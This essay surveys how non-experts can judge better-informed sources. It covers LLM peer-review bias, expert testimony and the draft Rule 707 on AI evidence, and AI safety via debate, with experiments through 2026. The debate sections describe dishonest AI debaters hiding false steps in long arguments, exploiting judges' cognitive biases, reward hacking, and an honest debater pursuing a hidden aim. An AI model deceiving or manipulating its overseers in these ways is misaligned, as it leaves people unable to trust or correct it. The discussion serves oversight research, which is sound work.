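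Using different models helps less when an editor averages their scores, because averaging can partly cancel biases that differ between models but not a bias they all share. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had different scoring biases on 300 conference submissions. But *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers and found that they systematically overrated the weaker ones, a bias that averaging their scores would not remove.

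There is less evidence on changing prompts and tools. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide telling referees to focus on importance, its scores for importance still did not predict publication. Tools look more promising. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers that could open a paper's code sometimes found faults there that no human reviewer had checked for, and the AAAI-26 pilot's purpose-built system caught more planted errors than the language model alone. Access to the hospital records might similarly help a reviewer of the Parkinson's paper, who could then count how many frail patients had stopped taking the drug. Even a dozen models would not have that number if they read only the manuscript.

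## Whether a judge can decide between sources that know more

Peer review assumes that the reviewer knows about as much as the author. A neurologist who learned how many frail patients had stopped taking the drug would understand why the number matters. The woman whose father has Parkinson's might not, and experts are increasingly in her position too, as Dana Moshkovitz was with OpenAI's unreadable proof. Courts have never made this assumption, and they regularly ask jurors with no scientific training to decide which of two toxicologists is right.

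The American judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors lack the knowledge to answer a question themselves, yet when the experts contradict each other, the same jurors have to decide between them. Hand wanted neutral experts to advise the jury. American federal judges can appoint such experts today but seldom do. In a survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the judges had ever appointed one.

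### How courts help jurors decide

Suppose a patient sues the maker of the blood-pressure drug, claiming that it caused a bad fall, and each side hires an expert. The jurors get help from four devices:

- **Opposing sides.** Each party has money at stake, so it has a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence. The jurors don't have to find them.
- **Cross-examination.** The other side's lawyer questions the expert in front of the jury. The lawyer might ask who paid for her research, how many patients dropped out of it, and whether she has ever written the opposite.
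- **The oath.** A witness who knowingly lies commits a crime, though prosecutors rarely charge experts over their opinions.
- **Admissibility.** The judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert at all.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 1993, federal judges have considered whether an expert's method has been tested, how often it gives wrong results, whether it has passed peer review, and whether other specialists accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

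But judges are usually laypeople in science too. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges in 2001, only about one in twenty clearly understood what an error rate is or what makes a theory falsifiable. Courts have admitted bad science for decades. In 2015 the FBI announced that its examiners had made erroneous statements about hair comparisons in at least 90% of the trial transcripts reviewed by then. Those trials had opposing sides and cross-examination, but a defence lawyer who can't afford an expert may not know what to ask.

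### How well jurors judge technical testimony

Jurors take expert evidence seriously. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors discussed the experts' testimony instead of simply deferring to it. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury in 78% of cases, and disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. This shows that jurors are not far worse than judges, but both could be wrong about the same science.

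Experiments with mock jurors can test this because the researchers choose the flaw. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff and colleagues gave 248 people eligible for jury service a trial summary in which an expert described his own study. Some read about a sound study. Others read about one that lacked a control group, had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one, but did not rate the other two flawed studies lower. The missing frail patients in the Parkinson's paper are a confound, so jurors would probably not notice the problem unaided.

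An opposing expert is supposed to provide that aid. In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera found that hearing one made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, whether the original study was good or bad. This is a serious problem for the adversarial method, because general distrust doesn't help jurors decide who is right. In a later, more encouraging experiment by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera, cross-examination that explained why control groups matter helped jurors to recognise a study that lacked one.

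Jurors also rely on credentials when they can't follow the evidence. In a 1996 study, Joel Cooper and colleagues showed mock jurors a trial about chemical exposure. Impressive qualifications made the expert more persuasive when he used a lot of technical language, but made little difference when he spoke plainly.

### A rule for AI evidence

An expert witness who uses an AI tool must already show under Rule 702 that it is reliable. But a party might present the tool's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes further, arguing that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on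 Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

Judge Jesse Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, published in August 2025, applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing it, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later predicted harmful effects on litigation and argued that existing rules were enough. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared lawyers would have to defend ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and that some commentators thought poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts.

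In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires a party to give its opponent reasonable notice. Normally the party would also have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

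The committee's draft note also covers systems that nobody can explain. Under the note, courts should usually exclude their output unless an expert can describe how developers trained the system and show, for instance through validation studies, that it seldom errs. This is close to a compromise between Koskinen, who wants somebody to understand the system, and Ortmann, who thinks testing can be enough. The note tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, so a good record on heart disease would do little to show that the Parkinson's agent is reliable.

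Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. In May the committee decided not to seek comments on its revised draft until technical experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On 15 October the experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft defines AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions to serve goals set by people, which could cover a satnav estimating an arrival time. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

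Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, but the law makes exceptions for some statements, and he thinks these exceptions would also sort AI evidence well. The committee considers the present hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would address this by extending the definition of hearsay. Either proposal would keep out some unreliable evidence, but jurors would still have to judge whatever the court admitted.

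### What a novice can go by

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to AI sources.

| Kind of evidence | With two human experts | With two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | The novice sees who answers objections | Available, but both systems may argue fluently for anything |
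| Agreement of other experts | Useful if they judged independently | Other models may share the same errors |
| Appraisals of their competence | Degrees, posts, opinions of colleagues | Benchmarks and outside evaluations |
| Interests and biases | Payment, ideology, friendships | The developer's interests, and a tendency to flatter |
| Track record | Often short or hard to find | Easy to collect for questions with known answers |

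Goldman recognised that a novice often can't assess an expert's premises. The novice can still notice that one expert has answered every objection while the other has ignored several. This is weak evidence, since a quick and confident speaker can look better than a careful one. Goldman had more hope for track records. A layperson can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can go outside at the time an astronomer predicted and see whether it does.

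AI systems could be easier than people to judge by their track records. Nobody can make a toxicologist answer a thousand old questions before a trial, but a tester could put them to an AI system overnight. The woman with the sick father would still depend on the tester to choose relevant questions and keep the answers secret. If the two systems are copies of the same model, they also have the same track record, benchmark scores and developer, so none of these helps her choose between them. Other experts might still agree with one side, but if those experts are AI systems too, she has little besides the arguments to go by.

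### Debate between AI systems

Debate, a method for supervising AI systems, deliberately puts the judge in this position. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer and against the other's.
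3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claims that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because a capable opponent would expose a false statement.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, Alice and Bob, that advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge did not need to think of passports or compare every possible destination, because each system had a reason to point out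 flaws in the other's case.

The same method can reduce a huge calculation to one easy check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are actually 25. Bob asks her to split her count, and she gives 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second figure is one too high, so Bob asks her to split that range too. After at most seven splits, Alice has to defend the claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime, and the judge can see that it equals 7 × 13. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 splits. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

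Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms from computer science. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge accepts Alice's answer *x* to question *q* after hearing Bob's reply *y*. In a debate with one statement each, Alice should win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. With a single adviser, a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of computation can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time (the class PSPACE).

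This theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters who always find the best move. In a small test, Irving and colleagues gave a program six pixels of a handwritten digit and asked it to identify the digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any, whereas in most arguments the judge has no guarantee that the evidence is real.

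### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The first experiments with written arguments were disappointing. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer questions about stories they had not fully read. Julian Michael and colleagues used the same stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), but allowed longer exchanges. The debaters were people who could read the whole story, show the judge verified quotations from it, and answer the judge's questions. For comparison, other judges worked with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

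In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. They compared judges who read a debate with judges who received no help.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

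When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that found the opposite when judges had a single adviser. They agreed more often with stronger advisers, and were wrong more often as a result.

But these judges had not read the stories, so the debaters could help simply by quoting the right sentence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps without this advantage by having weaker language models judge stronger ones on a range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate worked better than a single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results on the other tasks were mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google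 DeepMind paper, concludes that without hidden information, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

In the case of the Parkinson's paper, a debater could help the woman with the sick father by showing her the relevant table if she lacks only the hospital records. But if she wouldn't understand what the table implies, the early experiments give much less reason to expect that a debate would help her.

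### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. One was debate, and another required the overseer to find a fault deliberately hidden in code. When the stronger model led by 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but less than 14% of the time in each of the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success declined in all four games as the overseen model became stronger.

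In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts. They chose obscure topics in science and technology, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

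The improvement is encouraging because debate corrected some false beliefs even though the debaters had no secret document to quote. But the final figure of 57.6% seems to represent 53 of 92 judges. That isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, so debate didn't make people reliable judges.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less to add. The results are still discouraging for developers who hope to save human time by having weaker models judge debates.

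Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, as courts do. Human panels reached 65.3% accuracy with a weighted vote, but none of the methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels. In AI panels whose members were all alike, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

Other researchers have used debate for training, its original purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution to a problem, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model decides who wins. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate makes models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly. They also cite an experiment where debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters also learned to exploit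 the judge's weaknesses.

Human judges have such weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by building on an early impression. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The plausible range is 3 to 14 points, and Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides use the same tricks, as they probably would if training rewarded both for winning.

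### Errors that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection concerns long arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could split a false argument into many plausible steps. The opponent knew the conclusion was wrong but could not find the bad step, and the dishonest debater might not know where it was either.

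Suppose Alice defends the Parkinson's result with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false. If Bob has to challenge a particular step and can't tell which is false, he has a 1% chance of choosing it. The judge will then probably see Alice defend a true step, and the false one will go unexposed. Telling the judge to reject any argument this long would not help, because a sound argument may also need 100 steps.

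Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to point to the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

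Bob can now express his doubt accurately. If he knows that one of the 100 steps is false but not which, he can give each a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and she can gain little by proving that a step Bob rated at 99% is true. Bob can therefore defeat her conclusion with many small doubts, without anyone finding the error.

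The same doubts could defeat a sound argument. Bob could give 99% to each of 100 true steps, and the conclusion would look just as weak. The guarantee that true claims can win therefore depends on an assumption called stability, roughly that the conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument with several separate lines of evidence may meet this assumption, while a long argument in which every step is necessary may not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the protocol needs stability only to be useful. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but the judge may be unable to establish some true conclusions.

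This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and real systems may not learn to give honest probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even an honest debater could pursue a hidden aim, for example by using its arguments to reveal information it should keep private.

### When AI systems out-persuade people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. The paper covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems did better even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In one experiment, an AI was more than three times as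 effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These results are a strong reason not to let a person judge an AI source after hearing only its side, and not to expect a human expert to argue the other side. But the experiments measured how far people moved towards the persuader's position, not whether that position was true. They also matched AI systems against people, whereas debate matches an AI system against an equal.

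A calculation shows why it matters that debaters are equally skilled. Suppose that defending the truth triples a debater's odds of winning. If both debaters are equally skilled, the honest one wins 75% of the time. If the dishonest debater's greater skill triples its own odds, the honest one wins 50% of the time, and if it multiplies them by nine, 25%. When the debaters are matched in skill, only truth gives either one an advantage. If truth gives no advantage on some question, the judge does no better than chance, however skilled the two debaters are.

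So Hackenburg's finding neither refutes nor supports debate. Khan's result bears on it most directly. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those debaters had a text to quote from. Nobody has shown the same for questions like the Parkinson's one, where the judge could read all the evidence and still not understand it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems' advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. Debate can impose similar limits. For example, Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn within 100 words. Short turns give the judge time to think but leave less room to explain a difficult point such as confounding.

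Equal skill also has a drawback, because the easiest way to get two equally persuasive debaters is to run the same model twice, and copies share blind spots. If neither copy notices the missing frail patients, the judge won't hear about them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
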